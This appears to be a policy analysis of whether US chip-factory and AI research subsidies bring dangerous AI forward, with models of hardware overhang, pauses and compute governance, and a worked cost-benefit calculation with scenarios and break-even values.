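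Suppose that informative systems appear in January 2031 and dangerous ones in January 2033. A subsidy that brings both dates forward by ten days removes ten days of work before the informative systems appear and leaves the two years between the dates intact. If the subsidised chips start to help only in 2032, all the lost time comes out of those two years. Late chips bring dangerous systems forward by less, but each day they remove is probably more valuable. If a day in those two years is worth five earlier ones, losing five late days does as much harm as losing 25 early ones.

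Extra time is more valuable later, but how much more depends on how safety research works. In one version of Gan's model, research becomes more productive as AI improves, and older results lose some of their value. In that version, a 12-month pause lowers risk most if it begins about nine months into the takeoff. If early results kept their full value, there would be less reason to wait.

Grace describes a case where faster progress now would give the world more time to study advanced systems before dangerous AI arrives. If there is a limit to how fast spending on hardware can grow, pushing ahead today might leave less room for growth later. Advanced systems would then arrive sooner, but dangerous AI would arrive on the same date. She finds this plausible but thinks it could go either way.

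The tax credit could produce a weak version of this effect. Its 2026 deadline may lead some companies to start fabs now that they would otherwise have started in 2028. Chip output would then be higher around 2031 but back on its old path a few years later. If dangerous AI arrived in 2035, the boost would have mostly faded, and researchers would have had slightly better systems to study in the meantime. If it arrived in 2032, the boost would only have brought it forward.

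### The hardware overhang argument

Some people think that slowing AI down is dangerous because progress might later jump. Suppose a ban or a missing method holds AI back for several years while companies keep making and improving chips. When the obstacle disappears, developers can suddenly use far more compute, and AI passes quickly through levels of capability that it would otherwise have reached one at a time. According to *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies*, a 2023 post from the research group AI Impacts, safety researchers would then have less time with the most advanced models, and society would have less time to get used to them. If such a jump were certain, according to the post, it might be better to avoid a pause and hope that a shortage of compute keeps progress smooth.

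The table shows three possible paths for AI developers' compute, as a multiple of today's. It assumes that systems become informative at 4 times today's compute and dangerous at 16 times.

| Year | Smooth growth | Delay, then a jump | Delay, then normal growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 2 |
| 5 | – | – | 4 |
| 6 | – | – | 8 |
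| 7 | – | – | 16 |

If growth is smooth, dangerous AI arrives in year 4, after two years of informative systems. If growth is delayed and then jumps, dangerous AI arrives in the same year but with no warning. If growth resumes at its old pace after the delay, dangerous AI arrives three years later, in year 7, still after two years of informative systems.

The overhang argument favours a subsidy only if the subsidy makes the path smoother. The timing is wrong for that, because fabs announced today will probably open after the current shortage has ended and after many of the plants that companies are already building. Subsidised output would therefore come too late to ease the shortage and would add to any surge that followed.

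The leading AI companies' development compute could already jump somewhat, even though few AI chips sit idle. The five leading companies had a little under 40% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI used about half of its share to serve customers. If the five took over every chip, and all of them went from using half their compute for development to using all of it, their development compute would rise about fivefold. That equals a year and a half of growth at the current rate. This is an extreme upper limit, since nobody expects these companies to abandon their customers. Having 5% more chips would raise the limit by only 5%.

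One objection is that a delay may not end in a jump. AI Impacts looked for cases where another technology leapt ahead after a pause and found no clear example. Land speed records were a partial match, but the leap didn't last. The growth of the US navy between the world wars looked similar, but apparently for different reasons. A reader of AI Impacts replied that most technologies are held back by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be held back by compute, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause. That is a fair reason to doubt the comparison. But AI will soon take most of TSMC's 3-nanometre output, so a long ban on training new models would probably lead the company to build fewer fabs.

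Subsidies weaken this natural brake by making chipmakers less afraid of a glut, and the unsold chips from a glut would form an overhang. If governments ever pause AI, they will want the fabs to slow down too, but a company that has already built its fab with public money will have a strong reason to keep it running.

Another objection is that the jump, though real, does not make a pause pointless. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* points out that people often confuse the claim that an overhang makes a pause harmful with the weaker claim that it makes a pause less helpful than it looks. Gan's model supports the weaker claim. In the scenario, compute doubles every six months, even during a pause. If developers stop for 12 months at the start of the takeoff, they resume with so much more compute that the takeoff then takes 11 months instead of 18. The pause therefore delays the end of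 the takeoff by only five months.

The pause still lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points in this model, even if researchers learn nothing from it, because the waiting happens while AI is relatively harmless and developers then spend less time at the more dangerous levels. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk. Both results assume that a step to a more capable system is equally dangerous whether developers take it quickly or slowly. If rushed steps are more dangerous, as people who worry about an overhang believe, an early pause could raise the risk too.

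A subsidy would change this only slightly. With 5% more chips throughout, the takeoff after the 12-month pause would be about six days shorter. *If Anyone Builds It* has a different objection to racing ahead to avoid an overhang. It argues that researchers are much too far from knowing how to align AI for that to be survivable. Anyone who agrees would oppose the extra chips whether or not progress was smooth.

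More chips could also make an international pause harder to sustain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an example in which two countries stop developing more advanced AI, but each worries that the other will secretly continue. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to match the most advanced AI from before the pause. After two years it would need less than six, because its compute has kept growing. Once the other country has less than about seven months to respond, which happens in month 19, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

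If both countries had 5% more chips, they would reach that point about 13 days earlier. Halving the cost of monitoring would delay it by almost 13 months. The numbers are illustrative, but the comparison suggests that a subsidy's effect on the number of chips matters far less to an agreement than its effect on governments' ability to track them.

### Whether American fabs make AI easier to control

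Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why chips are a good place to regulate AI. Large AI systems need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that are hard to hide. Governments can restrict access to chips more easily than access to algorithms or copies of trained models. Chips are also easy to count, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses similar reasoning to propose a worldwide "Compute Pause Button", which would stop anyone from training a model with more than a set amount of compute.

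Supporters of US chip factories sometimes argue that chips made there would be easier to regulate than chips made in Taiwan. Whether they are right depends on which company a regulation applies to.

| Lever | Who has to comply | What a US fab adds |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of large training runs | AI developers and cloud companies | Nothing |
| Export licences | Chip designers, sellers and equipment makers | Little |
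| Location checks built into chips | Chip designers | Little |
| Register of all AI chips | Fabs, designers and buyers | Easier counting at the factory |
| Limit on chip production | Fabs | Direct legal authority |
| Government reserve of chips | Fabs and designers | Stronger power to demand priority |
| Conditions on grants | Companies that take the money | A contract the government can enforce |

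The United States can already use the first three levers without new fabs. The leading AI companies and their biggest cloud suppliers are American, so Congress could require them to report their training runs. Nvidia, AMD and Google design their chips in the United States, so Congress could also require them to build in checks that confirm roughly where a chip is, for example by timing its signals to known servers. Export controls already keep Nvidia's best chips out of China even though TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The controls also cover American chipmaking machines, which fabs abroad depend on, although the United States needs Dutch cooperation to restrict ASML's machines.

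A limit on production, by contrast, applies to the fab. Sastry and colleagues discuss a quota on how many AI chips companies may make each year, which would slow AI down and give safety work a chance to catch up. They also discuss a reserve, in which the government buys most advanced chips at market prices and decides how quickly to release them. The US Defense Production Act lets the Pentagon place orders that suppliers must fill first, and it would be easier to enforce against a fab in Arizona than against one in Taiwan.

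But even in the early 2030s, an American quota on the Arizona fabs alone would probably leave at least three-quarters of TSMC's advanced output unaffected, and the company could move some orders to Taiwan. To limit world output, the US government would still need to get Taiwan's agreement or act through Nvidia and the other chip designers. If either worked, it would hardly matter where the fabs were.

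American fabs would most help Washington limit chip production if Taiwan refused to cooperate or fell under Chinese control. Even then, the United States could restrict its own chip designers and equipment makers. If, to use invented numbers, there is a 10% chance that Washington ever wants to limit chip production and a 25% chance that it then can't get Taiwan's help, there is a 2.5% chance that its extra authority over American fabs would be useful.

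Spreading fabs around the world could make control harder. Chips are governable partly because few companies produce them, and each country that subsidises its own advanced chipmakers adds another government whose consent a worldwide limit would need. TSMC's Arizona site doesn't add a new company, but it gives inspectors more places to watch. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* examines a plan in which inspectors would count chips and audit data centres in both the United States and China. For that work, the location of data centres matters more than that of fabs, because developers train models in data centres.

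Grant conditions look more promising, since the government can attach almost any terms to its own money. Companies that take CHIPS Act grants already accept limits on expanding in China. The Commerce Department could also require them to report who buys their AI chips, or to let inspectors count the chips. However, most of the public money comes through the tax credit, which involves no negotiation. And chip designers, who decide what goes into an accelerator, have little reason to apply for factory grants.

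Sastry and colleagues are sympathetic to controlling AI through chips, but they think some government action on compute has probably already sped AI up. They cite public support for chip factories, which has helped companies cut costs, fund research and expand production. They also doubt that governments can speed AI up much further, because private companies now spend so much. This fits the earlier estimates that subsidies bring AI forward by days or weeks.

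Barnett and Scher ask which ways of concentrating AI in the United States would avoid speeding it up, a question that nobody seems to have answered. They list subsidies for American AI development among the methods that might speed it up. They also warn that control through chips may not last, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips that a dangerous system needs and other countries may learn to make their own. If they are right, fabs that open in the 2030s may start production when controlling chips is a less effective way to control AI.

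### The government's stake in growth

A government may not want to restrict chips even if it can, especially if it profits from selling them. In August 2025 Intel agreed to give the US government a stake of almost 10% in return for $8.9 billion, nearly all of it grants the company had already won. Intel received $5.7 billion when the deal closed, and the rest depends on work for a government chip programme, according to Kasanmascheff's *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*. The deal made the government Intel's largest shareholder, according to the L.A. Times opinion column *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give…* (2026), which says the administration has since taken stakes in dozens of public companies.

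The Intel stake gives the government little formal control. The government has no seat on the board, and Kasanmascheff reports that Commerce must generally vote as the board recommends. The deal also dropped Intel's remaining milestones, so the government in effect gave up conditions in exchange for shares.

Informal pressure may matter more. *Why did Intel give the US government a 10% stake?* (Attack of the Fanboy) describes company notes from the talks, which record a Commerce lawyer telling Intel to consider the value of a friend in the administration, who could help it with customers, among other things. According to the notes, the lawyer also warned that there would be consequences if the board rejected the offer. A shareholder is suing Intel's directors for giving in to pressure, and *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) reported in November that a judge would hear the case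 on 10 December. Intel's lawyers say there was some negotiation and that the deal freed the remaining grants. Either way, the pressure was for shares and growth, and nothing in these accounts suggests that officials asked for any control over AI.

The government's stake in Intel is too small to give it much financial reason to oppose limits on chip production. Trump valued the stake at about $11 billion soon after the deal. If limits cut Intel's share price by 10%, the government would lose $1.1 billion on paper, or about a quarter of what it spends on AI research in a year. It already has a larger interest in the industry through taxes and jobs. Governments also regulate other products they earn money from, such as alcohol and tobacco. Intel makes few of the chips that train frontier models.

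Nvidia is a more serious case. The same shareholder has sued its directors over alleged arrangements to pay the government 15% of certain sales to China and 25% of sales of more advanced chips. Nvidia's lawyers say the company only confirmed that it would follow federal regulations, according to Attack of the Fanboy. At $30,000 a chip, a 25% payment on 100,000 chips would bring the government $750 million. Refusing an export licence would then lose the government money, and export licences are the chip control that Washington has used most.

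finanzen.at's *President Trump Wants the Government to Buy Nvidia Stock* (2026) reported in December that Trump had raised the idea of a government stake in Nvidia, though there had been no talks and he had named no price. Nvidia sells most of the world's AI accelerators and has an enormous market value, so even a small stake would give the government much more to lose from slower AI than its Intel shares do.

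### Whether Washington would slow AI down

The idea of slowing AI down gained powerful support in 2026. In August the AI Futures Project put forward four options for regulating frontier companies, which Gan sets out:

- *A pause.* Companies would temporarily stop improving their most capable models and use their compute to serve customers.
- *Compute floors.* They would have to use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for published safety research.
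- *A research lag.* They could use only models at least nine months old to do AI research.
- *A risk limit.* Outside assessors would make sure that no company created more than a 1% risk of human extinction or a similar disaster per month.

None of these options depends on where anyone makes chips. Regulators would need to know how developers use their compute, which they could learn from the companies and their data centres.

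According to Gan's summary, Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued that slowing capability gains could give safety work an extra year or two. Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman agreed that companies should pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Each company has a reason to want its rivals slowed as well, so these statements are better evidence of their willingness to accept common rules than of what they would do alone.

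The government's response was much weaker than the companies' proposals. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI, another Associated Press article reported. The accord gives the government no power to make a company slow down, though an auditor could still find a serious problem and embarrass a company into doing so.

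Washington has also used its chip controls to hold China back, not to slow American developers, and has since relaxed them. By November it was involved in the leadership of Nvidia, the industry's most important company. According to Kasanmascheff, Nvidia said that advice from senior US officials had reassured its board before it reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. The administration could use that kind of influence to slow AI, but so far it has mostly used it to get chip companies to build more.

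A serious accident could change this quickly, as Grace's point about public opinion suggests. The government would then have most of the tools it needed, with or without subsidised fabs. The subsidies might change how willing it is to use them, and even a small change would matter. A subsidy that brings dangerous AI forward by ten days loses as much time, on average, as a fall of 2.7 percentage points in the chance of a one-year slowdown. If owning fabs and attaching conditions to grants made Washington 2.7 points more likely to order such a slowdown, that would make up for the lost days. If government shareholdings made it 2.7 points less likely, the expected loss would double. The administration's behaviour since 2025 makes the second case look somewhat more likely than the first, although nobody has measured either.

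## Adding up the effects, and what would reverse the sign

With middle values for every input, US subsidies for chip factories and AI research bring dangerous AI forward by about four days and raise the probability of catastrophe by about 0.04 percentage points. Many of the inputs are guesses. The guesses about chips and AI progress mostly change the size of the result, but the guess about whether subsidies make the US government more or less willing to slow AI down can easily reverse its sign.

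### The calculation

Factory subsidies can speed up AI by adding compute. Let S be the share of the world's accelerator wafers that subsidised American fabs make in the early 2030s. Without the subsidies, nobody would have built a fraction a of that capacity, and companies would have built a further fraction h abroad. The rest is a windfall. Moving a fab costs a fraction m of its output. If a fraction b of the extra wafers ends up as compute for AI developers, their compute rises by

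x = b × S × (a − h × m).

Each 1% of extra compute brings a capability forward by d days, provided that the capability doesn't exist yet, which has probability q.

The fabs are also insurance. If Taiwan's output stops for D days, which has probability w, the subsidised fabs avoid D × S × (a + h) days of delay. Moving fabs out of Taiwan might itself change the probability of a stoppage, by an amount j. Adding R days for research funding, and with x in percent, the timeline effect in days is

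T = q × [d × x + D × (w × S × (a + h) − j × (1 − S))] + R.

The risk effect depends on how many days of safety work the world loses on balance, N. If China speeds up by r days for every day that the United States does, and the United States responds in the same way, the acceleration grows to T / (1 − r²). American developers can win some days back by spending E days of any extra lead on safety. The subsidies may also change the chance of a one-year slowdown by c. So

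N = T / (1 − r²) − E − 365 × c,

and if each month lost raises the probability of catastrophe by k percentage points,

risk effect = k × N / 30.4.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S: subsidised share of accelerator wafers | 10% | 20% | 30% | TSMC's plans, judgement |
| a: capacity nobody would have built | 0% | 10% | 25% | Cost estimates with assumed investment responses |
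| h: capacity moved from abroad | 25% | 50% | 75% | Judgement |
| m: output lost by moving | 0% | 10% | 33% | Judgement |
| b: extra wafers that become AI compute | 0% | 50% | 100% | Judgement |
| d: days gained per 1% more compute | 2 | 4 | 7 | Growth models |
| q: chance the capability doesn't exist yet | 20% | 30% | 80% | Forecasts, high value is judgement |
| w: chance of a Taiwan stoppage | 5% | 15% | 30% | Forecasts, lowered by judgement |
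| D: length of the stoppage | 3 months | 12 months | 20 months | Published estimate, judgement |
| j: change in w from moving fabs | −3 points | 0 | +3 points | Judgement |
| R: days from research funding | −1 | 1 | 3.5 | Growth model, judgement |
| r: strength of rival response | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | Judgement |
| E: days of lead spent on safety | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Judgement |
| c: change in chance of a one-year slowdown | −3 points | 0 | +3 points | Judgement |
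| k: points of risk per month lost | −0.02 | 0.3 | 3 | Gan's model, judgement |

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has said that six Arizona fabs would hold 30% of the company's capacity for 2-nanometre and newer processes, according to UDN. But he called that share hard to reach, because Taiwan is expanding faster and Arizona has labour shortages and air-pollution rules. This report therefore uses 30% as the high value for S and 20% as the central value.

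The value of d depends on how fast computing capacity grows. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the total stock also grew 2.5-fold a year and better algorithms depended entirely on compute, 1% more compute would equal four days of AI progress. That figure would be higher if growth slowed in the 2030s, and lower if better algorithms depended partly on people.

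Gan's model gives a k of about 0.8 points a month if the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and about 3 if it is 75%. The central value is lower because an ordinary month probably achieves less without the strict rules that Gan's model assumes.

The central arithmetic is then:

x = 50% × 20% × (10% − 50% × 10%) = 0.5%

T = 0.3 × [4 × 0.5 + 365 × 0.15 × 0.2 × 0.6] + 1 = 0.3 × (2.0 + 6.6) + 1 = 3.6 days

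N = 3.6 / (1 − 0.04) = 3.7 days

Risk effect = 0.3 × 3.7 / 30.4 = 0.04 percentage points

Insurance accounts for 2.0 of the 3.6 days, research funding for 1.0 and extra compute for 0.6. The effect that worries people most, more chips speeding up AI, is therefore the smallest. Insurance is the largest, even though it matters only if there is a serious crisis in Taiwan.

### Three cases

The central result is one of a wide range of possible results. These cases combine inputs that could plausibly occur together, and all of them keep j and E at zero and r at 0.2.

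| Input | Clear acceleration | Almost no effect | Reversed sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| a | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| h | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| m | 0% | 10% | one third |
| b | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| d | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| q | 80% | 20% | 30% |
| w | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| D | 608 days | 91 days | 91 days |
| R | 3.5 | 0 | −1 |
| c | 0 | 0 | +1 point |
| k | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Timeline effect (T)** | **78 days sooner** | **3 hours sooner** | **6 days later** |
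| **Safety work lost (N)** | **82 days** | **3 hours** | **−10 days** |
| **Risk effect** | **+2.1 points** | **+0.001 points** | **−0.1 points** |

The subsidies would clearly bring dangerous AI closer if AI develops slowly enough for the fabs to open in time, every extra wafer reaches AI developers, compute grows by only about 70% a year, and better algorithms depend entirely on compute.

x = 100% × 30% × 25% = 7.5%

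T = 0.8 × [7 × 7.5 + 608 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.75] + 3.5 = 0.8 × (52.5 + 41.0) + 3.5 = 78 days

N = 78 / 0.96 = 82 days, and the risk effect is 0.8 × 82 / 30.4 = 2.1 points

This is about the most the subsidies could do without a strong Chinese response. It requires several unlikely things at once, including additionality of 25%, more than twice the central estimate. Dangerous AI also has to arrive late enough for the chips to matter. According to the note describing METR's eight-parameter model, any reasonable timelines model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. That leaves perhaps five years for the chips to have an effect.

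The subsidies have almost no effect on how soon dangerous AI arrives. Memory limits the number of accelerators, so extra wafers don't increase it, and AI develops quickly. Research grants draw about as much talent away from frontier companies as they add.

x = 0

T = 0.2 × [0 + 91 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.6] + 0 = 0.1 days

N = 0.1 days, and the risk effect is 0.3 × 0.1 / 30.4 = 0.001 points

Only a small insurance effect remains, worth less than three hours. None of these assumptions is far-fetched. The weakest is that b is exactly zero, because some of the public money goes to memory chips. Cato notes that SK Hynix's subsidised plant in Indiana will produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for AI processors.

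*Reversed sign.* Moving fabs to America costs a third of their output, because scarce experts take longer to open them there.

x = 100% × 30% × (5% − 60% × 1/3) = −4.5%

T = 0.3 × [4 × (−4.5) + 91 × 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.65] − 1 = 0.3 × (−18.0 + 0.9) − 1 = −6 days

N = −6.1 / 0.96 − 3.7 = −10 days, and the risk effect is 0.3 × (−10) / 30.4 = −0.1 points

The evidence for such a large loss is weak and getting weaker. TSMC has finished building its second Arizona fab and is installing the machines, with production due slightly ahead of its latest schedule, according to UDN. Equipment will start arriving at the third fab in September 2027, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). TSMC is also converting 5-nanometre machines in Taiwan to 3-nanometre work, so Arizona hasn't stopped it from expanding at home.

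The timeline effect and the risk effect can also have opposite signs. If the subsidies make a one-year slowdown two percentage points more likely and the other inputs stay at their central values, dangerous AI still arrives 3.6 days sooner when no slowdown happens. But N is 3.7 − 7.3 = −3.6 days, so the world gains safety time on average and the risk falls by about 0.04 points.

### Break-even values

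The next table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values. When all inputs are at their central values, N is 3.7 days. The last column gives the varied input's value at which N is zero.

| Input | N at low value | N at high value | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| S: subsidised share of wafers | 2.4 | 5.1 | none |
| a: capacity nobody would have built | 2.1 | 6.1 | none |
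| h: capacity moved from abroad | 3.2 | 4.3 | none |
| m: output lost by moving | 4.3 | 2.3 | 70% |
| b: extra wafers that become AI compute | 3.1 | 4.3 | none |
| d: days per 1% of compute | 3.4 | 4.2 | none |
| q: chance the capability doesn't exist yet | 2.8 | 8.2 | none |
| w: chance of a Taiwan stoppage | 2.4 | 5.8 | none |
| D: length of the stoppage | 2.2 | 5.1 | none |
| j: change in w from moving fabs | 6.5 | 1.0 | +4 points |
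| R: days from research funding | 1.6 | 6.3 | −2.6 days |
| r: strength of rival response | 3.6 | 18.8 | none |
| E: days of lead spent on safety | 3.7 | 3.1 | 3.7 days |
| c: change in chance of a slowdown | 14.7 | −7.2 | +1 point |

Only c, the increase in the chance of a slowdown, can reverse the sign of the total effect within its range. If the subsidies make a one-year slowdown just one percentage point more likely, that cancels the whole acceleration. The effect on the lead is too small to do this, because the extra compute adds at most 0.6 days to the lead and would have to add 3.7 days to offset the acceleration.

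The public argument about the credit is mostly about additionality, which determines whether the subsidies add to the world's compute but not whether their total effect is positive. With half the capacity moved from abroad and a tenth of its output lost in the move, the subsidies add compute only if more than 5% of the capacity is additional. Below 5%, they reduce the world's compute slightly, but insurance and research funding still make the total positive.

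The risk effect also changes sign if k does. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) concludes that delay tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks together, and to raise it if the risk from AI is comparatively low. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, the best date to build superintelligence depends on the background risk of extinction and on how fast safety research makes the system less dangerous. If other disasters carry a 0.2% chance of catastrophe a year, k is negative only when a month of safety work lowers the risk from AI by less than about 0.02 percentage points, which is roughly a fifteenth of the central estimate.

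Some people would also count the harm that AI could prevent in ordinary times. Bostrom argues that most people alive today will die within a few decades unless something like superintelligence changes that, so delay is harmful even without a catastrophe. Counting those deaths would make a few days of acceleration look better, but it wouldn't change the effect on risk, which covers only the probability of catastrophe.

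### A small effect of known sign and a large one of unknown sign

The chip and research effects probably bring dangerous AI closer, by a few days at most unless several inputs are near their high values. The political effect, c, could move the date eleven days in either direction, and the evidence barely favours one over the other.

Averaging the two would be misleading. Suppose there is an even chance that the subsidies make a one-year slowdown four percentage points more likely, perhaps because grant contracts let inspectors count chips, and an even chance that they make it two points less likely, because the government comes to depend on the industry's profits. N is then either 3.7 − 14.6 = −10.9 days or 3.7 + 7.3 = 11.0 days. The average is almost zero, as in the "almost no effect" case, but subsidies that could have an effect of about 11 days in either direction call for a different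 response from subsidies that have almost none.

If the subsidies do almost nothing, people worried about AI risk should spend their time on something else. If they are equally likely to do a lot of good or a lot of harm, it is worth finding out which, or changing the terms of the subsidies to favour the better outcome. Raising the chance of the good outcome from 50% to 60% would change the average by 2.2 days, more than half of the central effect.

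The Taiwan estimates have the same problem. The insurance term brings AI forward by two days on average, while a three-percentage-point rise in the chance of a stoppage would delay it by 2.6 days. A reader who saw only their small sum could easily miss that one of these effects involves a war.

### Studies that would change the answer

The Section 48D tax credit's deadline at the end of 2026 offers the best chance to measure how much chip capacity the credit added. Researchers could list every large chip project in the world, with its starting date and planned capacity, and see what each company does once new American projects no longer qualify. If American projects fall and foreign ones rise by as much, the credit mostly moved factories. If American projects fall and foreign ones don't rise, it added capacity. If nothing changes, it gave companies money for factories they would have built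 anyway.

Comparing 2026 with 2027 would give the wrong answer, because companies will hurry to qualify before the deadline, and a small early outlay is enough to do so. American solar developers did the same before their own tax credit deadline in July. They secured credits for more than 200 gigawatts of projects, nearly enough to double the country's solar capacity, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump clean energy tax credit cutoff drives project rush*. Suppose chip companies normally start ten American projects a year, but start 16 in 2026 and four in 2027. Starts fall by 75%, but the two-year total is still 20, so the deadline has changed only when the projects start. A good study would therefore count starts over several years and check whether companies finished the projects.

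It would also need a comparison group, since demand for AI chips could rise or fall in the same months. Plants that make chip materials and specialty gases might work, because they supply the same industry but don't yet get the credit. SEMI is still asking Congress to extend it to them, according to 박.

TSMC's plans offer two smaller tests. President Trump was due to break ground on the fifth phase of the Arizona site on 4 December, less than four weeks before the deadline, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026). The company has told officials in Texas that whether it builds a $22.6 billion fab in Brazos County depends on a property tax abatement. TSMC has an incentive to say this even if it isn't true. But if the county refuses, researchers can see whether TSMC builds the fab in Arizona or Taiwan, or drops it.

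N would fall from 3.7 days to 2.1 if the main study found no additionality, and would rise to 6.1 if it found 25%. Congress could still spoil the experiment by extending the credit. The Legal 500's *Post-Election Tax Outlook* (2026) lists an extension among the measures that Congress might add to a government funding bill in December, though Democrats may prefer to wait until they control more of Congress. Even a lapse would be hard to interpret if companies expected Congress to revive the credit a few months later.

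**The bottleneck, year by year.** Analysts disagree about what now limits the supply of AI accelerators. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues thought it was mainly wafers. Cortex Advisory's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* argues that the limit has moved from packaging to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), as TSMC's packaging shortfall shrinks from about 20% early in 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year.

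A dataset from Epoch AI could help settle this. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, the dataset assigns each component to the quarter in which chipmakers used it, not the quarter in which they sold the finished chip. Researchers can then see which component was scarce and which chip designer took the extra supply. A good test would be to look at what follows a sudden increase in the supply of one input, such as 3-nanometre wafers that phone makers gave up. Wafers were the bottleneck if accelerator output rises soon afterwards, but not if unfinished processors pile up for lack of memory.

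The effect of new subsidies depends on the bottleneck around 2030, so the study would have to continue for several years or forecast the bottleneck from companies' building plans. If processor wafers are scarce at that point, b moves towards 100% and N moves towards 4.3 days. If memory or electricity is scarce instead, the value of extra processor wafers falls towards zero and N falls towards 3.1 days.

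Anyone could now estimate how much the subsidies change AI timelines by using existing models. The AI Futures Project, METR, Epoch AI, and Whitfill and colleagues have all published timeline models that either take a path for compute as an input or calculate one. A researcher could remove the capacity that exists only because of subsidies, rerun each model, and compare the new dates with the original ones.

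METR's model is simple enough for a rough calculation by hand. In it, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and then more slowly, from twofold a year in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058. Software efficiency, S(t), grows according to

S′(t) = [L / (1 − f)]^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β),

where L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. As f rises, people concentrate on the tasks that remain, so research speeds up. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute, and β sets how quickly software becomes harder to improve.

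If each parameter is set to the middle of its range, effective compute (C × S) is growing about fivefold a year by the time AI can do 99% of the research. Adding 1% to C from 2030 onwards raises effective compute by 1% directly, and by roughly another 1% over three years through better software. At fivefold annual growth, effective compute rises by that 2% in 365 × ln(1.02) / ln(5) = 4.5 days, which is close to the central value of d.

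A proper run would need the same random draws with and without the subsidised capacity. METR samples its parameters from wide ranges, and the resulting dates differ by years, so separate draws would hide an effect of a few days. *GATE* could go further because it also calculates how much investors spend on chips and fabs. It has an optional setting in which investors undervalue the wider benefits of research, which would be a natural place to add a research subsidy.

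If these models gave a d of 7 days instead of 4, N would rise to 4.2, and if they gave 2 days, N would fall to 3.4. The models can't reverse the sign of the total, because they only convert compute into time.

**Structured forecasts of China's response.** Historical data can't isolate how China reacts to chip subsidies, because export controls changed at nearly the same time. The two policies may soon change together again. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach to this year's defence package three bills restricting China's access to AI chips and chipmaking machines. If Congress also extends the tax credit, nobody will be able to tell from Chinese spending alone which decision China was responding to.

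Forecasters can separate the two by answering conditional questions. One group of China specialists could estimate Chinese chip spending and accelerator output in 2030 assuming the credit lapses, and another assuming Congress extends it, with the same export controls in both cases. Assigning them to the groups at random would make it harder for them to adjust one answer to fit the other. If the answers barely differ, r is close to zero and N is 3.6 days. If the specialists expect China to match nearly every American gain, and the United States to respond in turn, r could approach 0.9 and N would rise to 19 days.

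None of these four studies measures c, the input most likely to reverse the sign. The same forecasters, or people who have worked in the US government, could estimate the chance that the government orders a one-year slowdown with and without its chip shareholdings, and with and without reporting conditions on grants. Their answers would be uncertain, but even rough agreement that the difference is below half a percentage point would do more to settle the sign than a precise estimate of additionality.

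### A factory credit, a packaging award and a safety grant

The verdict depends a good deal on the kind of subsidy.

In the central calculation, which excludes research funding, the factory subsidies bring AI forward by 2.6 days. If they cost about $100 billion in total, each $1 billion brings AI forward by 37 minutes. The factory credit is an expensive way to speed up AI because much of it pays for fabs that companies would have built anyway, and because a fab's wafers can go into phones and servers. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of the world's advanced processor wafers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*.

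*Packaging award.* The same four companies used over 90% of CoWoS packaging, so nearly all new packaging capacity goes to AI. Packaging capacity is also much cheaper to build than a fab. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reports that TSMC spends 10% to 20% of its capital budget on packaging, testing and mask-making, or roughly $6 billion to $11 billion in 2026. Tom's Hardware reported industry estimates that TSMC's CoWoS capacity will rise from about 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 to a target of 227,000 in 2027. DIGITIMES expects customers to need about 180,000. On these figures, each $1 billion of investment adds roughly 6% to 12% of the capacity customers need.

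Suppose the government pays 35% of the cost of new packaging plants and a tenth of the resulting capacity is additional, as with the factory credit. An award of $1 billion then adds nearly $300 million of plant, which at the middle of that range is enough for about 2.6% of the need in 2027. If demand grows by 80% a year, that falls to 0.8% by 2029. At four days per 1%, and with a 40% chance that the capability doesn't exist yet, it is worth

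0.8 × 4 × 0.4 = 1.3 days

if packaging is the bottleneck, and nothing if it isn't. With a 20% chance that it is (a judgement), the average is about six hours, or ten times as much acceleration per dollar as the factory credit.

The award could also make existing fabs more useful in a Taiwan crisis. Before 2030, Arizona's wafers may be of little use in one because nobody nearby can package enough of them. If the award opened American packaging plants six months earlier, it could add another day or two on average.

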